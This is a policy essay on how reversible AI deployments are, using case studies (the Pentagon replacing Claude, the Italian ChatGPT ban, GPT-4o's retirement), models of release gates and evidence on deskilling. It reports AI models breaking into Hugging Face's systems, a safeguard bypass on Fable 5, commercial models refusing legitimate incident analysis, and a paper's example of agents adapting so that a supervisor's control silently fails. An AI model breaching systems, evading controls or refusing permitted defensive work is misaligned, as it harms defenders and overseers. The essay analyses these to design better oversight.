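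The BBC reported that the phase-out had ended. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's story, 정 (2026) dates it to 5 October and explains that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was embedded in several systems. 정 puts the delay at about two months, but the BBC's story came only five weeks after the end of August. Measured from Davies's memo, the removal took at most 213 days, no more than a fifth longer than the planned 180.

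Maven seems to have moved sooner than the rest. According to Vincent, Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". If so, Palantir finished before the deadline, despite the rebuilding that one of Reuters' sources had expected. Michael gave no exact date, and a few users can keep calling a model after the main workflows have moved. Time to withdraw ends only when the last user stops, so a decision-maker should ask for records of requests to the model instead of an official's estimate.

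Officials regard the change as a success. Michael told reporters that it had "been great", and that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Neither is neutral, since Michael led the negotiations that broke down and Sankar credits the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth. The Pentagon appears to have published no comparison of speed or errors before and after the change.

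The contrary evidence is no stronger. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, so the gap is little evidence of how Claude compares with its replacements. On 26 October, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate substitute, but the two reports they cite as evidence of continuing trouble date from March.

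Michael thought the mistake had been to depend on one model, regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic. If that model had fallen behind its competitors, the military would have been stuck with it.

### Losing access overnight

The Pentagon had six months to prepare. When access ends without warning, users' first reactions are better evidence of how much they depend on a system, because they have had no time to arrange a substitute.

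Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) used data on more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers' hourly output in Italy with that in other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered. Over the same period, Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, indicated a significant rise in the use of tools to bypass the block.

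Italian programmers may have recovered quickly without learning to work without AI, since many probably regained access to ChatGPT and the order left other AI coding tools alone. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people adapt fast but lose output while adapting. The size of the initial fall is also less certain than it looks. Their later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that the ban briefly raised the quantity and quality of less experienced programmers' output, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, so few people could have reorganised their work around it, which makes the ban better evidence of the effects of sudden loss than of what happens when people depend heavily on a system.

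Circumvention matters for a release gate because it can hide continued use. A regulator that counts blocked accounts would conclude that withdrawal was complete within a day, although some people were still using the system and had become harder to detect.

Outages provide another test, because they have technical causes and users don't choose when they happen. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao studied US stock trading during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume fell, and it fell more for companies that had just released news. The price impact of trades also dropped, which fits the idea that some investors had been using ChatGPT to digest information and traded less without it. This design is good for detecting dependence that people might not admit to in a survey. It cannot show what would happen after a permanent withdrawal, because investors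 who expect the service back within hours have little reason to find a substitute.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order left it no time to identify which users were foreign (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). Two weeks later, the department allowed more than a hundred companies and some government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, and on 1 July Anthropic began restoring access to both models.

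Less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, according to Fortune (2026), so customers had a fallback from the same supplier. Users whom the order did not target lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from the others in time. However useful a system is, withdrawing it causes less disruption if the developer can switch it off for one hospital, or one kind of user, instead of for everyone.

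### Attachment to GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's standard model, from the menu. GPT-5 was more capable on most tests, and users could reach it in the same window. Users still protested in large numbers, though the withdrawal should have been easy if usefulness drives entrenchment. OpenAI promised within a day to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and did so within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any later removal.

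OpenAI later said it reversed the decision because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. A few had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion, so a better score on a mathematics test did not make up for losing it.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. The figure was low partly because OpenAI let only paying subscribers choose it, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still a very large number of people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

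In the roughly six months between OpenAI's two removals of GPT-4o, most users drifted to newer models while the old one remained available to those who wanted it. GPT-4o became much easier to remove, even though it was no less pleasant to talk to. Keeping an old system available alongside a new one seems to lower reversal cost considerably, though the developer must pay to run both.

### Three causes of entrenchment

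In these episodes, people found a system hard to give up because it was better than its substitutes, because they had rebuilt their work around it, or because they were attached to it. Each cause has a different remedy, but critics who treat usefulness and entrenchment as one quantity don't distinguish between these causes.

Superiority over substitutes is the cause most closely tied to usefulness, but it depends on the system's lead over the next best option. In February, officials thought Claude's rivals were behind. The Star reports that in May, Michael expected rivals to release models with capabilities similar to Anthropic's newest every month or two. By September, he claimed that Maven users preferred ChatGPT. If that is right, this part of the reversal cost largely vanished in about seven months, without Claude having to become less useful. It could rise again if one developer pulled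 far ahead.

People build more on a tool that works well, so some of the rebuilding after a withdrawal is a result of the tool's usefulness. How much work they would lose depends on design. Maven's workflows were written with one company's tools, while the start-ups that J2 Ventures backs could begin replacing Claude within days, though their work may just have been smaller and newer. An organisation can also keep its prompts, test cases and data in a form that another model can use, and put a layer of software between the model and its other systems so that it can change the model without changing the rest.

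Switching between models can be easy when an app can reach many developers' models through one connection, as it can on the marketplace OpenRouter. Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that new models on OpenRouter gained users quickly and settled at a stable level of use within weeks, and that apps commonly used several models at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Mert Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, added data from Microsoft's cloud service and found that the market's leaders changed often.

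This is evidence against the claim that useful systems are always hard to leave, since developers were paying for these models and presumably found them useful. But companies that sign up to OpenRouter have chosen a service designed to make switching easy, so they are the least likely to be stuck. An app that uses several models may also give each one a different job, in which case losing one would still leave a gap. Demirer and colleagues estimated the short-run price elasticity of demand at only slightly above one, so a 1% rise in price reduces use by little more than 1%. If customers saw models as interchangeable and could switch without effort, a small price rise should reduce use by much more.

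Attachment depends least on how well a system does its job. GPT-4o's users were attached to how it spoke. Developers decide how warm a model sounds, whether it remembers past conversations and whether it encourages people to treat it as a friend. A hospital's note-writing assistant needs none of these features. The Pentagon's users were less attached, and their attachment was harder to distinguish from a reasonable judgement about quality, since the contractors who called Claude the best may have been right at the time.

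Having a single supplier makes the first two causes worse. No other model had clearance for classified networks, so approvals that could have taken place years earlier had to happen during the withdrawal period. Users had no experience with an alternative, and nobody had reason to write workflows that would also work with a different model. Using one supplier was a procurement decision, and the Pentagon could have decided otherwise without making Claude any less useful.

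Having several suppliers also costs money, because each model needs its own approval, contract and tuned prompts. It may also leave the military dependent on the platform that holds the models. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, and that the platform holds the data as well as the models. The Pentagon can now change the model inside Maven fairly easily, but nothing in this episode shows that it could do without Maven.

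### Another model or no AI at all

Almost every user in these cases could switch to another AI system, which is much easier than giving up AI. If the hospital assistant were withdrawn and clinicians went back to unaided notes, they would lose 20,000 hours in the first month. If they switched to a rival product that saves 25 of the 30 minutes the assistant saves per shift, they would lose only about 3,300 hours, plus the work of installing the rival. The assistant is equally useful in both cases, so a reversibility metric has to name the fallback. Otherwise, a developer could report the smaller loss when withdrawal would actually cause the larger one.

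Hospitals can't fall back on a rival model if it has the same fault. If investigators found that every leading model gave the same kind of chest pain too low a priority, perhaps because they all learned from similar records, or if a court banned automated triage, switching suppliers would not help. The hospitals would need people to do the triage, and those people might be out of practice by then.

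The best recent evidence on how workers feel about going without AI comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR had been measuring how AI affects experienced software developers by randomly deciding, for each task a developer proposed, whether AI was allowed. In February 2026 it reported, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, that it was struggling to get developers to accept these terms. Some declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

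METR's estimates of the benefit were modest by comparison. Developers from its earlier study finished tasks about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though both margins of error included a slowdown. METR thought these figures probably understated the true benefit because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the data. Some developers may also have disliked working without AI more than the time saved would justify. The study cannot separate these explanations, but missing data of this kind would also distort a withdrawal drill. If clinicians can opt out of a drill, those who depend most on the assistant will opt out first, and the hospital will record a better result than it would get in a real withdrawal.

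## Setting a threshold without stopping useful systems

Removing Claude from the Pentagon took about seven months, so a release gate with a one-month limit on withdrawal would have blocked its deployment there, while a one-year limit would have allowed it. Whether a gate stops useful systems depends largely on its threshold and on what happens to systems that miss it. A larger version of the hospital example can be used to compare thresholds.

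### One assistant under different rules

Suppose the developer can sell its assistant to any number of hospitals, $n$. Each hospital gains a benefit of 1 unit a year. Withdrawing the assistant from all of them at once costs $0.005n^2$ units. The cost grows with the square of $n$ because hospitals that lose the assistant in the same week compete for the same temporary nurses and typists. The cost per hospital is 0.5 units with 100 hospitals and 5 units with 1,000.

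There is a 0.1 chance that the hospitals will have to withdraw the assistant. These figures are illustrative, and the example leaves out the harm that a flaw would do before anyone noticed it. The expected net value is

$$V(n) = n - 0.1 \times 0.005n^2 = n - 0.0005n^2$$

Under a fixed cap, the gate blocks any expansion that would push the reversal cost above 50. Growth stops at 100 hospitals, because $0.005 \times 100^2 = 50$, and the expected net value is 95. Under a cost-benefit rule, the developer can keep adding hospitals as long as each one adds more benefit than expected reversal cost. Growth then stops at 1,000 hospitals, with an expected net value of 500. But the reversal cost of a withdrawal would be 5,000, a hundred times the cap.

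Now suppose each hospital spends 0.1 on a fallback, such as keeping some triage nurses on the rota and running regular drills, and this cuts the coefficient from 0.005 to 0.00125. The same cap of 50 then allows 200 hospitals, and the expected net value is $200 - 20 - 5 = 175$.

At that size, the fallback costs 20 but lowers the expected reversal cost by only 15, from 20 to 5, so it isn't quite worth buying on expected value alone. It would break even at about 267 hospitals. But under the cap, the developer can't sell to the second hundred hospitals without the fallback. A cap can therefore give a developer a commercial reason to make its system easier to withdraw.

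The same fallback makes withdrawing from each hospital cheaper, so the cost-benefit rule allows 3,600 hospitals. This raises the total cost of withdrawing from all of them to 16,200.

| Rule | Hospitals allowed | Expected net value | Reversal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 50 | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| Cap of 50, with fallback | 200 | 175 | 50 |
| Cost-benefit | 1,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Cost-benefit, with fallback | 3,600 | 1,620 | 16,200 |
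| Cap of 2,000 | 632 | 432 | about 2,000 |
| Cap of 2,000, with fallback | 1,264 | 938 | about 2,000 |

### Where each rule goes wrong

A fixed cap doesn't depend on how useful the system is. If each hospital gained 10 instead of 1, a cap of 50 would still exclude the 101st hospital. The cap would also be the same for a system with a one in ten chance of needing withdrawal as for one with a one in a thousand chance. Critics who expect a gate to stop the most valuable systems are right about a low fixed cap.

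The cost-benefit rule avoids that mistake but, unlike a cap on reversal cost, requires an estimate of the chance $p$ that withdrawal will be necessary, which is hard to know for a new system. In this example, the rule allows $100/p$ hospitals, so a developer that halves its estimate doubles the number it is permitted. If the developer claims 5% and the true chance is 20%, the rule allows 2,000 hospitals and the expected net value is −2,000.

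The rule also fails when a withdrawal would cost more than the hospitals can afford. It treats a 10% chance of losing 5,000 as an expected cost of 500, but the hospitals would actually pay either nothing or 5,000, which is five years' benefit from every hospital. If they could raise only 2,000 between them, they would have to leave a faulty assistant running or switch it off with nobody to sort the patients, and either could cost more than the formula allows for. Even with enough money, they might not be able to hire enough trained triage nurses in a given month.

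This suggests setting the cap at the largest withdrawal that the people who would pay for it could carry out, and weighing expected cost against benefit below that cap. With a cap of 2,000 and the fallback in place, 1,264 hospitals can use the assistant and its net value is 938, nearly twice what the cost-benefit rule achieves without a fallback. A withdrawal would also cost less than half as much as under that rule.

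Another possible rule would require tested fallbacks to grow with adoption. Each hospital would have to pass a withdrawal drill before going live, and the share of clinicians with a tested fallback could never drop below, say, 80%. The rule would not turn away any hospital willing to spend the 0.1. Its main weakness is that hospitals usually drill one at a time. A hospital that gets through a drill with six agency nurses has learned little about how it would manage if a thousand hospitals called the same agencies in one week. The drills would have to involve many hospitals at once, and the gate would still need a cap, because requiring fallbacks does not by itself keep adoption small enough for the hospitals to afford reversing it. Developers can also fake a fallback, so an outsider has to check that it works.

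Releasing in stages lets the developer correct its estimate of the coefficient, since nobody knows the true value at the start. Suppose it is 0.01 instead of 0.005. If the developer pauses at 100 hospitals and runs a joint drill, the results imply a reversal cost of 100 instead of the expected 50. With the corrected coefficient, the cost-benefit rule would stop the release at 500 hospitals. A developer that had gone straight to 1,000 would learn the same thing when the reversal cost was already 10,000.

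Releasing in stages also has drawbacks. Hospitals later in the queue wait for a system that may be good, and each stage adds customers who would object if the next one were refused. The system can also become harder to reverse at hospitals that have already passed, as it becomes entrenched there, so regular rechecks are still needed in addition to those before each expansion.

The rules work best together. A tested fallback reduces the reversal cost, a cap based on ability to pay limits the worst case, and stages replace the developer's assumptions with measurements. The low fixed cap is the simplest to administer but also the most likely to block a useful system.

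### A control that operates but no longer works

All of these rules assume that a withdrawal method that works at one stage will still work at the next. In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) question that assumption for multi-agent systems, in which many AI agents divide up a task. They call such a system reversible if an authorised supervisor can remove a particular capability, keep it removed while the agents adapt, and later restart useful cooperation under new authority.

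Their formal condition is that some authorised intervention must keep a specified harm below a risk ceiling while useful service stays above a floor. The interventions that meet both requirements make up the feasible set:

$$F = \{\, J \in A \;:\; R(J) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ S(J) \ge u \,\}$$

Here $A$ contains the interventions $J$ that the supervisor may use within a stated budget and a stated part of the system. $R(J)$ is the worst-case probability that the harm still happens within a fixed period, allowing for a declared list of ways the agents might adapt, make repairs or work together. $S(J)$ is the useful work that continues under the intervention. The ceiling on $R(J)$ is $\epsilon$, and the floor on $S(J)$ is $u$. $A$, $R$ and $S$ depend on the system's history and current state, including what the agents remember and who has delegated authority to whom, so the feasible set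 $F$ changes as the system does. A system can grow as long as $F$ contains at least one intervention at every step.

This condition does not directly limit the system's size or usefulness. It also allows a cap on reversal cost, which can be part of the supervisor's budget.

Han and Boyle give the example of a delivery company run by AI agents. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications running. At first every delivery needs a new route, so the supervisor can close a region, such as during a flood, by withholding its routes while deliveries continue everywhere else.

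Then checkers start keeping verified routes as reusable plans, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. These improvements speed up deliveries without breaking any rules. But the next time the supervisor withholds routes to a closed region, a checker passes a stored plan over a repaired link to a dispatcher, and the vehicles go in anyway. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer keeps vehicles out. Routine measures of speed and compliance would not have revealed the change.

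The company could have prevented this by adding a dispatch gate before the old control failed. The interface that sends out vehicles would accept a request only with current authorisation for that region. Checkers could keep their stored plans, because a plan would no longer be enough to send a vehicle. Han and Boyle call this a control handoff, in which the supervisor tests the new control and puts it into effect before retiring the old one. They acknowledge that the gate is easy to design once somebody knows about the bypass, which is hard to discover in advance.

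Shutting everything down does not satisfy the condition. It meets any risk ceiling, because a company that sends out no vehicles sends none into the closed region, but it also provides no service and so falls below any positive service floor. A developer therefore can't pass the test by showing that it can switch the system off. Han and Boyle still accept shutdown as a legitimate outcome when there is no safe way to restart.

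In the hospitals, a selective intervention might send every patient with chest pain straight to a nurse and leave the assistant to rank everyone else. That would work until the bed-allocation software began to reuse the assistant's stored rankings. Staff could then switch off the assistant's chest-pain function, and those patients could still be at the back of the queue. The measured time to withdraw would still be very good, because the function itself stopped in a minute.

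An intervention can also work even if no one can prove it does. Han and Boyle call a control effective if it actually meets both limits, and justified only if it meets them under every history that fits the available records. If nobody logged that a dispatcher had delegated its authority, the dispatch gate may still be effective, but no one can rule out a bypass from the records. A release gate has to require justified control because whoever decides on the release sees only the records.

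Han and Boyle propose a revocability record. For each harm the supervisor wants to be able to stop, it lists the intervention, the effects it blocks, the adaptations it allows for, the evidence behind it, the service that must continue and the events that require a new check. For the dispatch gate, those events are any new communication link and any delegation of the authority to dispatch. Anyone updating the system must first state which of the record's claims the update preserves, replaces or leaves unsupported. Connecting the hospitals' bed-allocation software would have triggered a new check, even though the number of hospitals had not changed.

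They also suggest separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it. Restrictions agreed beforehand would take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards, while restoring the service would need new evidence and independent approval. Someone must also be responsible for choosing $\epsilon$ and $u$, because that choice determines whose risk and whose service count. If the developer chose them, it could pass by setting a service floor too low for patients to accept.

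The paper is a research proposal and reports no experiments. Han and Boyle suggest testing the idea by copying one group of agents into several branches, letting each branch learn and delegate differently, and giving them all the same order to restrict something. Until someone runs this test, no one will know how often growth disables a control or how burdensome a handoff is. The worst-case probability is the weakest part for practical use because it depends on which adaptations designers have thought of. The revocability record looks usable now, because a hospital can write down what its controls depend on without estimating that probability.

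### What a wrongly blocked release costs

A threshold that is too strict also does harm, most obviously by delaying benefits. In the hospital example, limiting the assistant to 100 hospitals when 1,000 could have used it gives up 405 of expected value a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes this harm from personal experience in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. He still goes on to argue that AI development should slow down.

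Blocking a release can also take a tool away from people who would use it for protection. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company's staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Commercial models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the team finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The refusals came from safeguards rather than a regulator blocking a release, but a defender without access to a model is in much the same position. Commey acknowledges that one incident can't show how often this happens.

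Commey builds a welfare model around the idea that withholding an AI model delays only those who can't get a substitute. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, may steal the model or use a foreign one. Small organisations trying to defend themselves often can't. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which a group finds a substitute and $q$ the capability that the withheld model would give it. After $t$ years, an immediate release has added an expected

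$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

to what the group would have had anyway. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43. After one year, release adds about 0.43 to the attackers' capability and 0.47 to the defenders'. If defenders find substitutes faster, the result reverses. In one of Commey's cases, release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers. Opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have nothing, gain almost the full value of $q$.

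The full model also counts misuse, wider benefits and a one-time charge for weights that nobody can recall. It compares four policies, first at the baseline and then at 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Release policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Public weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
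| Controlled access through the developer | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Public weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Only controlled access lets the developer withdraw the model permanently. A gate that always required recall would therefore lead to a worse policy in almost 82% of these combinations. Commey cautions that the shares aren't probabilities. They also depend on the ranges of the assumptions, with controlled access best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide.

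The baseline assumptions also favour openness. They give public weights with safeguards an annual benefit of 0.34, against 0.08 for controlled access, and set the penalty for losing recall at only 0.38. If that penalty were above about 0.73, controlled access would beat the immediate release of safeguarded weights. Nobody has measured the penalty, so the model can't show whether a particular release should go ahead. It does show that a gate's designers need to give recall a finite value instead of treating it as worth any sacrifice.

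Commey's policy of giving selected defenders early access resembles a staged release, and the model can be used to identify when a stage is wasted. Defenders gain a head start only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, a one-year stage succeeds about 11.0% of the time, and even an endless one would succeed only 11.1% of the time. A developer that wants credit for a stage should therefore report what people accomplished during it, because its length is a poor measure of its benefit.

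Users may also respond to a blocked release by moving to a rival. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June, *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described the shutdown as an opening for Chinese competitors. This description doesn't show how many customers left.

How good the substitute would be depends on how long the block lasts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If other tasks follow the same pattern, a block of a few weeks leaves users with a noticeably weaker alternative, but after half a year they may be able to download an open model close to the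 blocked one.

A joint assessment by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cybersecurity. Commey adds that Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which few hospitals could do themselves.

A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can stop using it at any time, and no supplier can take it away overnight. But if researchers later find that the model ranks chest pain too low, the developer can't switch off the copies and may not know who has them. This is a serious drawback for reversibility. Recall matters even more for misuse, because attackers don't want to stop using the model.

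Displacement can also make a gate's figures misleading. Suppose the cap limits one developer to 100 hospitals, and 400 of those it turns away buy a rival system that has the same fault but isn't subject to the gate. If all 500 hospitals have to withdraw their systems in the same week, they compete for the same nurses and the total reversal cost is $0.005 \times 500^2 = 1{,}250$. The gated developer would still correctly report a reversal cost of 50. A regulator therefore needs to apply the gate to every supplier of similar systems in the market and measure their reversal costs together, particularly if the products share a base model.

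Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps users dependent on the provider. A company may therefore recommend controlled access as the reversible option while profiting from the entrenchment that a reversibility gate is supposed to limit.

### How much a delay costs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more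 than a few months apart.

Anthropic has delayed one training run but has not stopped its research, so most of the work that leads to stronger models continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will have little effect on the pace of AI. Its model predicts that dangerous capabilities will arrive a median of two to three days later, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

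In the same model, a restriction that applies repeatedly has a larger effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that doing so throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

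These are forecasts from one model of AI progress, but they suggest that the benefits lost through a delay like Anthropic's are also small. Much of the research that produces dangerous capabilities produces useful ones too. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect Anthropic's current models, so customers can keep using them. Any safety benefit from the pause will come mostly from the work done in those six weeks. Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that include alignment.

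Intended users can lose much more when a release is blocked. If a gate holds back the hospital assistant for six weeks, hospitals lose six weeks of its benefits, however quickly research advances elsewhere. The two-to-three-day estimate therefore supports pausing development for safety work more than blocking a finished product that hospitals are waiting for.

### Adding conditions instead of forbidding

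Much of the loss from a wrong decision comes from treating a missed threshold as a refusal. Suppose the developer wants to expand from 100 hospitals to 200, with no fallback in place. The expected net value at 200 hospitals would be 180, but the reversal cost would be 200, and the cap is 50. If the gate blocks the expansion, the net value stays at 95, a loss of 85. If the gate instead requires every hospital to pay for and test a fallback, the reversal cost falls to 50 and the net value is 175, only 5 less than without the condition.

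The US government tried both approaches in June, starting with the export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, letting it find software flaws an attacker might exploit. At the end of June, Fable 5 became widely available again, but only American organisations approved by the government could use the more powerful Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI also temporarily limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers. Restricting access in this way preserved the benefits only for approved organisations.

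Commey suggests similar conditions for defenders who need a model that would be risky to publish. They could keep a vetted copy on their own machines, or the provider could give identified responders emergency access, with a secure log that others review afterwards. Commey also suggests that the developer write down which events would reopen its decision, such as the release of a comparable foreign model or a failure to deliver promised safeguards. A mistaken restriction could then be lifted before the next scheduled review.

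Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly distinguishes halting AI development as a whole from choosing its pace. Leicht thinks halting and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, but adds that nobody has yet worked out what pacing would involve in practice. Conditions on a release are easier to specify, because a safety board can name the hospital, the drill and the deadline.

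Conditions can also fail, because the system keeps running while people work to meet them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans to let companies deploy models once they have argued convincingly that the models are safe. Westover expects commercial pressure and unclear standards to turn such arguments into a stamp of approval, and compares the plan to braking only near the edge of a cliff. A hospital group could make the same mistake by granting repeated extensions to hospitals that have not hired their triage nurses. A condition needs a deadline and an automatic consequence for missing it, such as a freeze on expanding the system to new hospitals.

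The gate's strictness should also depend on the worst possible outcome. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that the stakes of over-regulating AI are tiny compared with those of under-regulating it. This is persuasive for systems that might cause a catastrophe, where wrongly blocking a release loses some months of benefit, but wrongly permitting one could do far more harm than a later withdrawal would prevent. It is much less persuasive for software that writes clinical notes, whose faults are limited and which thousands of clinicians would miss.

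One way to choose between attaching conditions and blocking expansion is to check Han and Boyle's feasible set, the authorised interventions that still meet both the risk ceiling and the service floor. If the set contains at least one intervention, the hospitals can contain a fault while they improve their fallbacks, and conditions are usually enough. If it is empty, the hospitals would have to choose between tolerating a fault and running an emergency department that can't sort its patients. The gate should then block any expansion until they have restored a working control.

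## Changes in skills and beliefs that withdrawal leaves behind

A hospital group can have a working control, a tested fallback and a withdrawal time under seven days, and still find that the assistant has changed its staff's skills or beliefs. Withdrawal time does not measure, for example, whether triage nurses have become worse at spotting heart attacks.

Suppose the nurses used to recognise 95 of every 100 urgent cases on arrival, but after three years of checking the assistant's rankings they recognise 90. They still pass the withdrawal drill because they see every patient within fifteen minutes, which was the service floor in the hospital example. But if the ten hospitals receive 20,000 urgent cases a year, the nurses will miss 2,000 a year instead of 1,000 until their skill recovers. A stricter floor would detect a drop that large, but probably not a drop from 95 to 94.8, which would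 still mean 40 more missed cases a year.

### Practising with AI and working without it

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues taught nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of solutions.

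Tsipursky (2026) recounts in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that GPT Base raised pupils' practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. Bastani and colleagues conclude in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* that pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch" and that the tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm. They assigned the tools at random, so the difference in exam scores is evidence of a causal effect. The trial covered part of one term at one school, so it can't show whether the gap closed once pupils went back to practising alone.

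The pupils had not lost a skill, because they were learning the material for the first time. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word deskilling only for the decay of a skill someone already had, and describes it as in principle the easiest kind of harm to reverse, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. The hospitals could have both problems. A senior doctor who has stopped taking patient histories may need a few weeks of practice, but a junior doctor who never learned to take one needs to be taught, so a fallback that depends on junior doctors could take much longer to restore.

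Programmers showed a similar failure to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 of them to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and everybody could search the web. Afterwards they all took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the available marks, although Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would need to check an AI's work. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

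This experiment was also randomised, but it lasted about an hour, and the programmers did not need to know Trio for their jobs. With 26 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.78 standard deviations or larger. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between people. Small trials that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect, so the measured 0.74 may well be too high.

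Both trials suggest the design of the tool matters, but the evidence about users' habits is weaker. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found that people who handed the coding over to the assistant, or relied on it to fix errors, averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. People who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions averaged between 65% and 86%. The groups behind these averages had between two and seven members, and people chose how they worked, so those who were already better learners may have been more likely to ask such questions.

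In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger sample. In their second experiment, 585 people worked on fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone solved three more without it. The AI group got 71% right and the control group 77%. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had asked for answers. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, though people had again chosen how to use the AI. The first experiment had found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding participants probably kept more weak performers in the AI group.

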